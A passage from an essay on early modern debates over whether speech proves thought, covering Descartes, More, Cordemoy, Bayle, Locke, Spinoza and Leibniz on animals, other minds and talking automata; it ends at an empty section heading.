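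In 1641 Descartes answered only that the question was out of place, because a mind meditating in private can experience its own thinking but cannot tell from that experience whether animals think. It would have to find out later, by investigating what they do. He gave a proper reply five years later in the letter to Newcastle, where he argued that nobody can say animals talk to each other and we merely fail to understand them, because dogs and some other animals express their passions to us and would also express their thoughts if they had any.

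This reply works well for dogs, which live with us, want things from us, and go to some trouble to get our attention. It is much weaker for a bat or a whale, which has no reason to tell us anything and may call at pitches we cannot hear.

More pressed the case for dogs anyway. The first of the *Four Letters of Henry More to René Descartes*, from December 1648, is full of admiration for Descartes until More comes to animals. He then calls Descartes' acumen "as rigid and cruel as iron" and complains that Descartes denies animals life and sense because they cannot plead their cause before their judge. He argues that a parrot could not imitate our voices without hearing them, and sees no reason to deny that a parrot asking its master for food at least understands its own wishes. He also describes a hungry dog that, after stealing something, slinks about, greets nobody, and turns away with its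 nose to the ground, as though it knows what it has done and expects a beating.

The parrot that asks for food is the same kind of example as the magpie, which Descartes had already dealt with in a letter More could not have read. Descartes says he can easily explain the cunning of dogs and foxes by the structure of their bodies. More's next letter, of March 1649, has better examples. More writes that dogs wag their tails as we nod our heads, and beg at table with short barks. Sometimes, he adds, a dog nudges its master's elbow with a paw, as respectfully as it can, to remind him that he has forgotten it.

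Descartes replied that these are only movements that accompany passions, and that we must distinguish them carefully from speech. More assumes the point in dispute when he says the dog is "reminding" its master, since a hungry dog with no idea of forgetting might nudge an elbow just the same. But Descartes' answer is too easy, because animals signal mostly about food, danger, company and mates, and he can trace any such signal to a passion. His rule is a fair test only if some possible behaviour would count against him. He does name one, a sound or gesture that indicates something belonging to thought alone and not to natural impulse. A dog that let its master know about something of no interest to dogs would be some evidence of this. Critics of later experiments with apes have similarly complained that most of the signs the apes learned were requests.

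Ninety years later the French Jesuit Guillaume-Hyacinthe Bougeant published a half-joking book in defence of animal language. It sold extremely well, and his order punished him for it. The title page of the 1739 English edition, *A philosophical amusement upon the language of beasts*, describes him as "now confined at La Fleche on Account of this Work". Descartes had gone to school in the same town. Bougeant's worst offence was probably to propose that demons awaiting the Last Judgement serve as the souls of animals, which gave animals minds but no claim to heaven. The book also reached New Spain, the Spanish colony centred on Mexico, where someone was reported to the Inquisition for possessing a Spanish translation. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science examines that complaint.

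Bougeant maintains that animals speak and understand each other as well as we do, and sometimes better, but that their language expresses only what they feel. In his view, nature has given them the knowledge they need to stay alive, avoid harm and keep the species going, and they have no abstract ideas and no curiosity about anything else. They have names for their passions but cannot form composite phrases as we do.

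The linguist Noam Chomsky took this up in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). He thinks the important idea in Descartes is the "creative aspect of language use", meaning that human speech is unbounded and not fixed by stimuli, yet still appropriate to the situation. His verdict, as reworded in Superphysics' *La Mettrie and Bougeant*, is that Bougeant set out to refute the Cartesian position and ended up reaffirming it. Descartes could give a mechanical explanation of a language that only names passions.

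Chomsky is right about the language. Bougeant's animals communicate exactly as Descartes said animals do, though Bougeant calls it speaking. But Bougeant does not conclude from this that they have no thoughts. He says they know the material objects that strike their senses and know how to look after themselves.

### What silence proves

Descartes infers that a creature which speaks, in his sense, must think, and also that a creature which never speaks does not think. These inferences are easily confused, but someone can accept the first and reject the second. Similarly, a lit window at night is a good sign that somebody is home, but a dark house is not necessarily empty, because the people inside may be asleep.

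To infer from animals' silence that they have no thoughts, we need another premise, that an animal with thoughts would express them. Descartes supplies it in his remark about dogs. They constantly show us their hunger and joy, so it would be odd if they had thoughts and never expressed one. This makes their silence some evidence that they have none. But he assumes, without argument, that whatever enables a dog to express hunger would also enable it to express a thought. A baby can express hunger long before it can tell anyone what it has noticed.

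Descartes is more cautious in his letter to Henry More of February 1649 than he had been in the *Discourse*. He is certain that nobody can prove that animals think, but he does not believe that anyone can prove that they don't, since the human mind "does not reach into their hearts". He can only ask what is most probable. He finds a single argument that animals think, which he says has persuaded everybody since childhood. Animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours, so they probably feel as we do, and since our way of feeling includes thought, they probably think too.

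Descartes sets several arguments against this one. In convulsions the human body moves violently without the mind's help, often in more varied ways than the will produces, so bodies can manage complicated movements alone. He repeats that nature should be able to make better automata than people can. He also thinks it more likely that worms, gnats and caterpillars all move like machines than that every one of them has an immortal soul. His main argument is that no animal has ever used real speech, which he calls the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. That wording fits his caution, because a creature without speech might still think, and we would have no way to be sure.

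This may be consistent with Descartes' "none at all" of 1637. He told Gassendi in 1641 that the matter called for an investigation of behaviour, and such an investigation could hardly give more than a probable answer. In 1637 he may have thought that a strong probability was proof enough.

More thought that a different argument had led Descartes to his position. For a dualist like Descartes, anything that thinks must have a soul distinct from its body, and therefore an immortal one. He had to hold either that animals were immortal or that they were machines, and he chose machines. More asked why he had not preferred immortality, as Pythagoras and Plato had. Descartes' letter to Newcastle gives More some support. In it, Descartes allows that someone might suppose animals to have a much less perfect kind of thought, since their organs resemble ours. He replies only that they would then have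 immortal souls, that we have no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, and that oysters and sponges are too imperfect for it to be credible. But dogs differ greatly from oysters, and anyone who does not share his view of the soul can attribute thought to dogs without attributing it to oysters.

Descartes told More that he did not deny animals life, or sensation so far as it depends on a bodily organ. He added that his opinion was less cruel to animals than kind to people, since it cleared people of any suspicion of crime when they killed and ate animals. It would clear them only if it were true, and he had just said that nobody could prove it.

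More's sharpest objection was that infants do not speak either, at least for some months, though they cry, laugh and get angry. He trusted that Descartes did not doubt that they have thinking souls. Descartes answered in April 1649 that he judged infants to have minds only because he saw that they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to show any certain mark of thought.

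Descartes lets an infant's likeness to adults outweigh its silence. He is judging whole kinds. One silent creature proves little, but if no dog has ever spoken, although some dogs learn far better than others, then dogs as a kind lack whatever speech requires. This is reasonable, but he has accepted an argument from likeness, and Henry More could ask why an infant's likeness to an adult should count for so much more than the likeness between a dog's sense organs and a man's.

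Newcastle's wife, the philosopher Margaret Cavendish, had dined with Descartes twice in Paris. She spoke only English, which he did not speak, and she remembered him as a man of very few words. In her *Philosophical Letters* (1664), published fourteen years after his death, she called it a very weak argument to conclude that other creatures have no knowledge, sense or reason because they cannot talk as people do or make signs as deaf people do. She also thought speech was no great proof of excellence, because "a talking man is not so wise as a contemplating man". She added that a hand and a heel cannot talk to each other, yet each has its own sense and knowledge.

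Her example of the hand and the heel will persuade only those who share her belief that all matter perceives and knows. Descartes could also point out that the contemplating man would answer if asked a question, and a dog would not. But she is right that having a thought is different from expressing it, since people keep thoughts to themselves all the time. Descartes therefore has to show why an animal could not have thoughts without expressing them.

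### People who lose their language

Doctors now know of people who can still think despite losing much of their speech. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can barely produce or understand words, although their tongue and ears may work well enough.

Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe trouble with grammar. The men could not reliably tell who had chased whom in a sentence such as "The boy chased the girl". Yet they could do subtractions, in which the order of the numbers matters just as much, and solve problems with brackets, where one calculation sits inside another. Evelina Fedorenko and Varley (2016) review wider evidence in *Language and thought are not the same thing* and report that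 people with global aphasia can do arithmetic, solve logic problems, find their way around and work out what someone else is thinking. In brain scans of healthy adults, the areas that respond strongly to sentences do not respond in this way to sums.

These people learned to speak before they fell ill, so they do not show that anyone could come to think this way without ever having a language. Many of them can also still point, draw or gesture, which Descartes would count in their favour. But he told More that all human beings use speech, however stupid or deranged, and that is hard to maintain for the worst cases of aphasia. Aphasia also undermines his explanation of why animals are silent. He told Newcastle that animals have the organs for speech, so they must lack thoughts. But a person with aphasia may have a working tongue and plenty of thoughts and be missing a part of the brain that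 connects them, and a dog might never have had such a part.

Descartes could easily have explained aphasia. When Gassendi argued that the mind must be bodily because it weakens along with the body, Descartes replied that a craftsman with a faulty tool works badly even if he knows his craft well. On this view, a stroke that takes away speech has broken one of the mind's tools. But if a mind can be unable to speak because a tool in the brain is broken, an animal that never had the tool could also have a mind, and Descartes would have no way of telling such an animal from a machine.

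## Cordemoy on how we know that other people think

Descartes used speech to judge whether machines and animals think, but he seldom worried that the people around him might be machines. Géraud de Cordemoy (1626–1684), a Paris lawyer and one of Descartes' leading followers, asked how he could be sure that they weren't. His *Discours physique de la parole* appeared in 1668, and the English translation, *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech, Conformable to the Cartesian Principles*, came out in London the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy*, the book made him famous, and Molière used him as the model for the Master of Philosophy in *Le Bourgeois gentilhomme*, who teaches a rich tradesman how the mouth forms vowels.

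### Bodies like his own

Philosophers now call Cordemoy's question the problem of other minds. Lagerspetz (2025) sets it out in three steps. We know about thinking by looking inward. All we can observe of other people is their bodies and behaviour. So anything we claim to know about their thinking rests on an uncertain inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes this radical doubt, in which everybody else might be an automaton that thinks and feels nothing, from the everyday doubt about whether a friend is really pleased with a present.

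Philosophers usually trace the problem of other minds to Descartes. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Other Minds*, they most often quote the passage in the Second Meditation where he looks out of a window at people crossing the square. He sees only hats and coats, which might cover automata, but he judges that men are wearing them. Lagerspetz argues that Descartes' own texts don't support scepticism about other minds, and this passage supports his reading. Descartes is showing that we perceive things by judging and not just with our eyes, and he doesn't ask whether he has judged correctly.

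Manning (2012), in *Descartes, Other Minds and Impossible Human Bodies*, says that Cordemoy's book was probably the first devoted to scepticism about other minds. Manning thinks this doubt requires the ideas that I know my own mind directly and that a human body could live and work without a mind. Cordemoy held both. In an earlier book, published in 1666, he had distinguished what his soul does from what his body does, and concluded that his soul does nothing to keep his body alive.

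In the *Discours*, Cordemoy writes as if he had never been sure that anyone else existed. He sees bodies that look just like his, and he has "a great inclination" to believe that they have souls. But he decides not to count anything his own body could do alone as evidence of a soul. This rules out eating, sleeping, breathing and walking, as well as moving out of the cold and running away from danger, though he admits that the other bodies seem to do these last two things with as much discernment as he does.

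Cordemoy is more impressed when other people act against their own interests. Some of them leave food and shelter and run to places where they are almost certain to die, as soldiers do in a siege. He finds in himself a will that can oppose what his body is inclined to do, and he can hardly help believing that they have one too. This evidence doesn't depend on speech, but it is weak, because moths also fly into candles and a Cartesian has to explain that without giving them souls. Cordemoy puts more weight on the coherence of what other people say.

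### Engines, echoes and parrots

Cordemoy grants that a machine could utter words. He imagines one with parts that distribute air and open pipes, and argues that if these parts work in a fixed order, they can never change it. Once the machine has said its first word, the usual words must follow, whereas the people he listens to hardly ever say words in the same sequence twice.

This engine is less capable than the machine in the *Discourse*, which produced different words depending on where someone touched it. It is more like a pinned barrel, which plays the same tune whoever is listening. Cordemoy doesn't consider a machine whose next words depend on what it has just heard, though his own physiology suggests one. He says that the nerves of the ear and the larynx are so closely connected that a sound which shakes the brain sends spirits to the throat and prepares it to make the same sound.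 Repetition makes the movement easier, which is how he explains a parrot's talk without giving the parrot a soul. But he then needs to explain why a sound could not also prepare the throat to make a different one.

Cordemoy denies that an echo or a parrot speaks. To speak, he says, is not to repeat the words one has heard but "to utter others to their purpose". A rock that returns an echo throws back the air that hits it, much as it would throw back a ball. A parrot makes a new sound, but Cordemoy thinks it imitates people less well than the echo does. The parrot may go on making the sound long after everyone has stopped saying the word, while the echo repeats only what someone has just said.

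Facial expressions and cries don't prove that other people think, either. Cordemoy saw in a mirror that his face would show others whether he was happy or sad. But these natural signs follow the state of the body, so a body without a soul might show them too. He can also fake them.

Words are signs "of institution", which means that people have agreed on what they signify and can agree to change it. Cordemoy says that he can agree with some of the bodies around him to give a sign a new meaning, and that only those who were part of the agreement then seem to understand him. Suppose he and a neighbour agree that "rain" will mean his landlord. When he says that he can see rain coming, the neighbour looks for the landlord and everybody else looks at the sky. Cordemoy thinks that making such an agreement takes reason. This may be the best experiment in the book, because nobody could have prepared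 a machine in advance for a meaning that two people had only just invented.

### What would convince him

Cordemoy then lists what he would need to see before he believed that the other bodies think:

1. They make signs that have nothing to do with the state of their bodies or with keeping themselves alive.
2. Their signs agree with the ones he has used to express his own thoughts.
3. They give him ideas that he didn't have before and that relate to what he already had in mind.
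4. There is "a great sequel between their signs and mine", so that each speaker's remarks follow on from the other's.

Suppose Cordemoy finds a bookshop closed and asks a stranger when it will open. The stranger says not before Thursday, because the bookseller has gone to Rouen to bury his brother. Cordemoy says he has already paid for an atlas, and the stranger tells him to ask the bookseller's daughter, who has a key. Cordemoy asks whether she went to Rouen too. The stranger says no, she never got on with her uncle.

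Nothing in the stranger's body explains why he mentions Rouen. He isn't hungry, and the bookseller's absence neither helps nor harms him. This is close to Descartes' requirement that signs not express a passion. In *Creative Minds Like Ours*, an article on Chomsky's use of such Cartesian observations, Carchidi (2024) quotes Cordemoy as excluding signs that concern the speakers' "conversation". The 1668 translation has "conservation", meaning self-preservation, which makes much better sense, since Cordemoy could hardly want signs unrelated to the conversation. Carchidi also takes the condition to be that the signs have no necessary connection with the speaker's surroundings. Cordemoy's wording is narrower and concerns only the speaker's body. The stranger's surroundings did prompt him, since he mentioned the bookseller only because someone asked.

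The stranger's signs agree with Cordemoy's because he uses words as Cordemoy would and applies them to the same shop. He doesn't have to share Cordemoy's opinions, and could have said that the shop was open and the door was only stuck. A man reading aloud from an almanac would produce sentences unconnected with his own body, but they would not agree with Cordemoy's question. The two speakers don't need to start with a common language. Cordemoy explains how a traveller could learn one from people who knew nothing of his, by pointing at things and listening for the word they repeated most often. Given time, he could have come to recognise Montaigne's Basques as thinking beings this way.

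Cordemoy did not know about the death in Rouen until he was told. An echo could have repeated his question in perfect French, but it could not have given him new information. Giving new information is not enough by itself to show that something thinks. A weathercock also does this when it shows which way the wind is blowing, but it cannot answer a question about yesterday's wind.

The stranger's last answer depends on the whole exchange. To understand it, a listener has to know that "she" is the daughter and that her uncle is the man the bookseller went to bury. A passer-by who heard only the last question and answer would miss most of this. A machine could have a good reply ready for each separate question and still go wrong here, unless it kept track of what both speakers had said.

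Cordemoy adds new information and continuity to Descartes' test, which in the *Discourse* requires only that each answer fit the sense of what people say. "I don't know" would have fit everything Cordemoy asked about the bookshop, but it would have taught him very little. He is less demanding in another way, because he never requires a speaker to cope with *everything* people might say. He relies instead on the number of his conversations, saying he has made "many a thousand like trials".

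In some of these, after many signs of mutual understanding, he found that the other person was trying to deceive him. Cordemoy takes this as further evidence of thought, because a liar deliberately gives signs that don't match what he thinks, as Cordemoy does when he fakes a smile. The argument works better for speech than for behaviour in general. Descartes had accepted that some animals may be cunning enough to deceive us, but he still thought they were machines.

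### A belief it would be unreasonable to refuse

If the other bodies do all this, Cordemoy writes, "I shall not be reasonable, If I believe not" that they are like him. He thinks doubt would be unreasonable, but he does not deduce their thoughts from something certain, as he can deduce his own existence from his own thinking.

Elsewhere he sounds more confident. In his preface he says that people could not possibly speak to such purpose without reason, and later he writes of having "infallible reason" to believe that they have souls. He had resolved at the start to accept only what was evident, so he had a motive to say his result met that standard. But his argument supports only the more modest conclusion. He has shown that rocks, parrots and an engine with a fixed sequence of words could not have talked to him as the stranger did, but a mechanism he hadn't thought of might. His certainty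 is much like the moral certainty that Descartes allowed the reader of a long cipher.

Descartes introduced his two tests to detect machines, and Newman denies that passing them would prove the presence of reason. But Cordemoy, a loyal Cartesian on this subject, uses speech to establish that other people have souls.

Cordemoy's strict starting rule implies that newborn babies have no souls. He says that good sense would oblige him to believe that a body has no soul if it does only what a body can do alone, and a newborn does nothing else. Later in the book, however, he marvels at how children use their reason to work out what words mean, which they must begin to do before they can talk. He should have made only the weaker claim that a silent body gives him no reason to believe it has a soul.

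### Bayle and the other people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the historian Leonora Cohen Rosenfield, who wrote that this argument got very little attention after Cordemoy, as if he had said the last word. At least one critic, the French Jesuit Gabriel Daniel, thought there was more to say. His satire on the Cartesians appeared in Paris in 1690 and in London in 1692 as *A voyage to the world of Cartesius*.

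Daniel asks what is so special about "coherent discourse". As Des Chene reports the argument, the movements of the lips and tongue don't require a mind, and neither do the sounds, since magpies make them. That leaves only the coherence as a sign of a mind. But animals act coherently all the time, and the Cartesians say this is mere mechanism. If they are right, Daniel argues, the coherent talk of other people could be mechanism too.

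The French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle took up the objection in *Rorarius*, an article in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697). The article is named after the diplomat who had watched the singing dog. Bayle thought Cartesianism was probably weakest on this point. In Des Chene's translation, he asks what man "would dare to say that only he thinks" and that everyone else is a machine. Bayle says people would consider such a man madder than the inmates of an asylum. He compares this consequence to the peacock's ugly feet, which spoil the effect of its feathers.

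Bayle thinks that any argument implying that other people are machines must have gone wrong somewhere, and he gives a good example of how such an argument can be extended. Gómez Pereira, a Spanish physician who had denied feeling to animals in the previous century, faced opponents who said that animals act as if they had reason although they have none. He asked why he could not say the same about feeling. A sceptic can ask the same question about other people.

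Cordemoy's list gives the Cartesians a fairly good first answer. Bayle's own example of animal intelligence is a dog that leaves a plate of meat alone when it sees its master holding a stick. The dog's behaviour is coherent, but it only serves to keep the dog fed and unbeaten. Daniel's marks of coherence, which include answering a sound with a similar one, are also much easier to meet than Cordemoy's. Two birds can answer each other's calls without telling each other about distant events.

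Daniel has a better argument. He accepts that order must come from a mind, but says the mind need not be inside the thing that shows the order. A watch keeps time because the watchmaker was intelligent. God might similarly have built the stranger so that his lips said all the right things about the bookshop. This objection is especially awkward for Cordemoy, one of the first occasionalists, philosophers who hold that God is the only true cause of what happens in the world. On this view, when Cordemoy wants to speak, God moves his tongue. If God moves the stranger's tongue as well, the words show that a mind is at work, but it might be only God's.

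A Cartesian can reply that God would then be deceiving us, and that God is no deceiver. Descartes argues this way for the existence of material things, because we are strongly inclined to believe in them and would have no way to discover our mistake if they didn't exist. Cordemoy is just as strongly inclined to believe that other people have souls. But most of us are also strongly inclined to believe that dogs feel pain, and Descartes called that a prejudice of childhood. To treat the two beliefs differently, the Cartesian has to say that we can correct our mistake about dogs by noticing that they don't speak. The reply then depends on the language test again, and Daniel's objection was that speech might be mechanical too.

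Descartes also gave an answer that doesn't mention speech. When Henry More asked how we know that infants have minds, he replied that they have the same nature as adults. Manning takes this to be an appeal to the natural origin of the human body. In Manning's view, Descartes believed that bodies in general can exist without a mind but human bodies cannot, so wherever we find a human body we also find a mind. This reading is hard to reconcile with the *Treatise on Man*, where God makes a body like ours before adding a soul, unless Descartes meant that only as a supposition.

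Even if Manning is right about Descartes, the reply works for infants only because More already accepted that adults have minds. Someone who doubts that any other person thinks knows of only one human body with a mind, his own, so he would be generalizing from a single case. Cordemoy's method avoids this weakness because he can talk to other people one at a time.

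## Locke's parrot and Leibniz's automaton

Bayle and Daniel asked whether the Cartesians could prove that other people have souls. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) found other weak points in Descartes' argument from speech to thought and from thought to an immaterial soul. Locke was willing to infer thought from speech, but he did not believe anyone could prove that what thinks is immaterial. Leibniz was sure that the soul is immaterial, but he held that a body could talk without its help.

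### The parrot that kept chickens

Locke's parrot appears in the chapter on identity that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He copied the story from the English diplomat Sir William Temple, who had heard it from Prince Maurice, a former governor of the Dutch colony in Brazil. People said that a parrot there had asked and answered ordinary questions like a reasonable creature. Some of the prince's attendants suspected witchcraft, and one of his chaplains could never bear a parrot again. The prince told Temple that some of this was true and a great deal false. He had not believed the reports but was curious enough to send for the bird.

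When the parrot came into the room, it remarked on how many white men were there. Someone pointed to the prince and asked what it thought he was, and it answered that he was some general or other. The prince asked where it came from and whom it belonged to, and it named a place called Marinnan and a Portuguese owner. It said its job was to look after the chickens. The prince laughed and asked whether it really did. The parrot said that it did and knew very well how to, and it clucked four or five times, as people do when they call chickens.

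The parrot spoke "Brazilian", which the prince did not understand. He had two interpreters, a Dutchman who knew Brazilian and a Brazilian who knew Dutch. He sensibly questioned them separately, and they gave the same account. But both men may have heard the rumours beforehand, and the prince told the story more than twenty years after leaving Brazil.

If the conversation happened as he described it, it came close to meeting Cordemoy's conditions. The parrot told the prince things he did not know, no passion explains its answer "some general or other", and its remark about knowing how to keep chickens answered his doubt. Descartes would have wanted to hear more, because visitors probably asked the parrot little besides where it came from and what it did all day, and its owner might well have taught it the answers.

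Locke can make his point even if the story is false, because Temple, whom he thought an able man, seems to have found it credible, and both Temple and the prince kept calling the speaker a parrot. Locke thinks that if this bird and all its kind had always talked this way, we would accept them as "a race of rational animals" but still call them parrots, not men.

Locke is discussing the meaning of the word "man" here, and he thinks it stands for an animal with a certain bodily form. On his view, a creature with our shape but no more reason than a cat would be a dull, irrational man, and a cat that could philosophize would still be a cat. He says that even if we were sure the soul of the Roman emperor Heliogabalus was in one of his hogs, none of us would call the hog a man.

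Descartes offered his two tests as ways of recognising real human beings. On Locke's account, speech cannot identify humans, because a rational parrot would pass the language test without being one. Descartes could have conceded this without much harm to his argument. He mainly wanted to know which creatures have rational souls, and he had told Henry More only that no animal had ever used real speech. If a whole race of parrots could talk, he would have had to grant them souls like ours.

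Locke defines a "person" as a being that can think, reason and reflect, and that recognises itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He doesn't call Temple's parrot a person, but it seems to fit the definition, because it says where it came from, who owns it and what it is good at. The French physician La Mettrie later used the story too.

### Words without ideas

In Book III of the *Essay* (included in Project Gutenberg's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, 2004), however, Locke says that ordinary parrots and several other birds can learn to make articulate sounds but "by no means are capable of language". A speaker must also use the sounds as "signs of internal conceptions", to make the ideas in his own mind known to others. In Locke's view, a word stands only for an idea its speaker has, so a speaker with no such idea is only making a noise. A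 child who has noticed nothing about gold except its bright yellow colour means just that colour by "gold", and will call part of a peacock's tail gold as well.

This is close to what Descartes said about magpies, but Locke applies it to people too. Locke says we learn many words before we have the ideas they stand for, so some adults as well as children speak several words "no otherwise than parrots do". A student might use the word "substance" correctly throughout a philosophy examination without knowing what it means. Descartes counted people as speakers and excluded magpies, but in Locke's view the same person may speak when using some words and only make noise when using others.

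Locke's requirement explains what language is, but we can't use it as a test, because he also says that a man's thoughts are "invisible and hidden from others". He has to judge Temple's parrot by its answers, as Descartes would. Its most impressive answer may be the one in which it called the prince a general, because it had presumably never seen him before and still found a general word for him. Locke thought that language would be of little use without general words, since nobody could learn a separate name for every sheep and crow. Elsewhere in the *Essay* he denies that animals can form the general ideas that these words require. He still thought they could perceive, remember and reason to some degree, and he did not conclude that they are machines.

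### Whether matter can think

A creature that uses words as signs of its ideas thinks, and Descartes would conclude that it has an immaterial soul. Locke says in Book IV that we cannot know whether it has one. God may have given "some systems of matter, fitly disposed" the power to perceive and think, or he may have joined an immaterial thinking substance to that matter. Locke finds the first possibility not much harder to understand than the second, because we do not know what thinking consists in.

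Locke supports this with an argument about sensation. As far as we can conceive, a moving body can only move other bodies. Yet a needle moving through the skin causes pain, and we have no idea how. Dualists think the motion produces pain in an immaterial soul, but they can explain this only by saying that God wanted it so. Locke asks why God, if he can do that, could not produce the pain in the body itself.

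Locke did not claim that matter thinks. Michael Ayers, a historian of philosophy, describes thinking matter in this passage as an open possibility "for us", meaning that nothing we know rules it out. When Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, attacked the idea, Locke replied that the thinking substance in us is very probably immaterial. Leibniz quotes this reply in his long commentary on Locke, *New Essays on Human Understanding* (Jonathan Bennett's version, 2017). Locke did think it contradictory that God, the first thinking being, is matter. He also thought religion did not need proof that the soul is immaterial, because God made us able to feel and think in this life and can do so again in another.

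Locke does not accept Descartes' premise that a thinking thing cannot be material. Descartes had argued that mind and body are different because we clearly conceive of them as different, but Locke doubts that we conceive of them well enough to settle the question.

This does not affect what Descartes said about machines. Locke's thinking matter has a power God has added, and Locke never suggests that wheels and pipes would start to think if arranged well enough. He could agree with Descartes that clockwork will never hold a conversation. He could also accept that people's speech shows they think, and still say they may be made entirely of matter, because speech does not show what a speaker is made of.

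### What nobody knows about the body

Descartes also needed to show that no arrangement of a body's parts could produce speech. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza had already questioned this in his *Ethics*, which his friends published in 1677, after his death. Spinoza held that the mind cannot make the body move and the body cannot make the mind think. In a note to this proposition, he says that no one has yet "laid down the limits to the powers of the body" (translated in Lander University's *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*). He argues that nobody understands the body's mechanism well enough to explain everything it does, that animals do many things beyond human cleverness, and that sleepwalkers do things they would not dare do awake. Descartes had used sleepwalkers in the same way in his letter to Newcastle, but he had made an exception for speech.

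Spinoza expects people to object that a body could not build a temple or paint a picture unless a mind guided it. He replies that they don't know what a body can do, and that the human body is far more complex than anything people have made. Descartes had said much the same about animals' bodies to explain how a dog could be a machine.

Spinoza also expects his opponents to say that, in our experience, the mind alone decides whether we speak or keep silent. He answers that the world would be much happier if people found it as easy to keep silent as to speak. A drunk man believes he is freely saying things he will later wish he had kept to himself. A delirious man and a talkative child also believe they are speaking freely, when in fact they cannot stop. We also dream that we are choosing to speak, when we are either saying nothing or talking in our sleep because the body is moving on its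 own.

The drunk man shows that we control our speech less than we suppose, but he doesn't show that people can speak without thinking, since what he blurts out may be what he thinks. Descartes accepted a madman's talk as evidence of a soul, and he would have accepted a drunkard's. Someone who talks while asleep is a better example for Spinoza, but sleepers seldom answer questions to the point.

Spinoza did not believe that speech occurs without thought. He held that a decision in the mind and the corresponding state of the body are the same thing, which we can explain either through thought or through the laws of motion and rest. On this view, a woman who asks for the salt is thinking about salt, but the movements of her tongue also have a complete physical explanation. Spinoza could not supply that explanation for even one sentence. But he argued that Descartes had no right to assume that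 none existed, since Descartes had called a machine with enough organs morally impossible without knowing how many a body could hold.

### A ship with nobody at the helm

Leibniz went further than Spinoza's appeal to ignorance by offering a theory of how the body could produce all its own movements, including those of speech. He compared soul and body to two clocks that always show the same time. The clocks might agree because something connects their pendulums, as in the common view that soul and body act on each other. They might agree because a man keeps adjusting them, as God does in Cordemoy's occasionalism when he moves the tongue whenever the soul wants to speak. Or each clock might be so well made that it keeps perfect time by itself. Leibniz preferred this last explanation. In his theory of pre-established harmony, God created soul and body so that each follows its own laws and they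 always agree.

Suppose Julius Caesar decides to address the Senate. According to Leibniz, this decision arises from Caesar's earlier thoughts and perceptions, while his tongue moves because of earlier movements in his body and its surroundings, not because of the decision.

Bayle challenged Leibniz's theory in "Rorarius", which Des Chene calls a disputation without a thesis, because Bayle rejects both the Aristotelian and the Cartesian views of animals before he turns to Leibniz. Jonathan Bennett has translated Bayle's objections and Leibniz's answers in *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (2017). In a note added to the second edition of the *Dictionary* in 1702, Bayle asks us to imagine a ship that perceives nothing and knows nothing, and that nobody steers, not even God. For several years it always has a favourable wind, avoids currents and rocks, anchors in suitable places, and enters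 a harbour just when it needs shelter. Bayle thinks that making such a ship would take all of God's infinite power, and that ships could not by their nature have such an ability anyway. Yet he thinks Leibniz asks us to believe something even more astonishing about the human body.

Bayle then applies the theory to Caesar. If Leibniz is right, God could have annihilated Caesar's soul the day after creating it, and the body would still have gone to the Senate at the same time and uttered the same words. A human body has an almost infinite number of parts, and heat, cold, damp and the impact of other bodies constantly disturb them. Bayle cannot see how the body could undergo these disturbances for a lifetime and never fail to match the soul. He adds that no Cartesian would accept that God could make bodies that mechanically did everything we see other people do.

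Caesar is a much harder case than the talking machine in the *Discourse*, which only needed a phrase for each place where someone touched it. Caesar has to reply to senators who interrupt him and remember what he promised them last month.

### The machine that walks around a town

Leibniz had the new edition by May 1702, according to the editors of his *De l'ame et du corps (zu Bayle)*, one of several responses he wrote over the following months. In private comments on Bayle's note, he accepts that Caesar's body would have gone to the Senate without its soul, and says there is nothing strange about it. A craftsman as great as God could make an automaton that did a servant's work and carried out its master's orders for years. Its structure would be enough, because its maker would have known in advance what the master was going to want, and it would not need to understand the orders or adjust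 itself to the master's thoughts. Leibniz thinks our bodies are servants of this kind.

Leibniz doesn't think such a feat necessarily requires God. In a 1702 reply to Bayle, written for a learned journal, he says that a man could undoubtedly make a machine that walked around a town for a time and turned at the corners of certain streets. A far more perfect but still finite mind could foresee and avoid far more obstacles. If the world consisted of a finite number of atoms that obeyed mechanical laws, as some people believed, such a mind could predict everything that would happen in a given period. It could then build Bayle's ship and launch it at the right time and place, or build a body that simulated a man. Leibniz says that these two tasks differ only in degree. He himself believed that every part of the world is infinitely complex, but he thought God's knowledge was more than sufficient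 to comprehend it.

Leibniz can therefore accept much of what Descartes says about organs. His automaton may need a separate provision for each situation, as the walking machine needs one for each corner. But he thinks one machine could contain enough of them, because people make a limited number of decisions and God knows them all. Descartes could not easily object, since he had relied on God's superior workmanship to explain how animals could be machines. Leibniz also points out that a Cartesian would accept that God could make such a human automaton, and would deny only that our neighbours are automata without souls. This fits what Descartes meant by "morally impossible", which did not rule out what God could do by his absolute power.

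The walking machine depends on its maker's foresight, so it will bump into a cart left across the street unless its maker knew about the cart. A talking machine of the same kind would fail when an examiner changed the subject, unless its maker had foreseen this too. A maker with perfect foresight would have. God knew what every senator would say to Caesar, and he would also have known about Cordemoy's agreement with his neighbour that "rain" should mean the landlord.

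The automaton could thus pass every test that anyone actually gave it, but it might not have answered sensibly if somebody had asked it something else. Descartes' phrase *tout ce qui se dira en sa présence* literally means everything that *will* be said in its presence, and foresight is enough to meet that requirement. Massey takes the test to cover anything that someone *might* say, which is a stronger requirement and probably closer to what Descartes had in mind. We assume that Caesar could have answered questions that nobody asked him. In Leibniz's physics, a different question would have struck the ear differently and had different effects in the body, but his argument from foresight does not guarantee that those effects would have included a good answer.

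Leibniz also says that even our most abstract thoughts are accompanied by letters, symbols or other signs, and that something in the body can correspond to these signs. Bennett illustrates this with a calculation involving the square root of minus one. Nothing in a mathematician's body could resemble that number, but the body can register the symbol for it. Words are signs too, so a body could presumably go through a whole verbal argument by mechanical steps.

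### How speech could still be a sign

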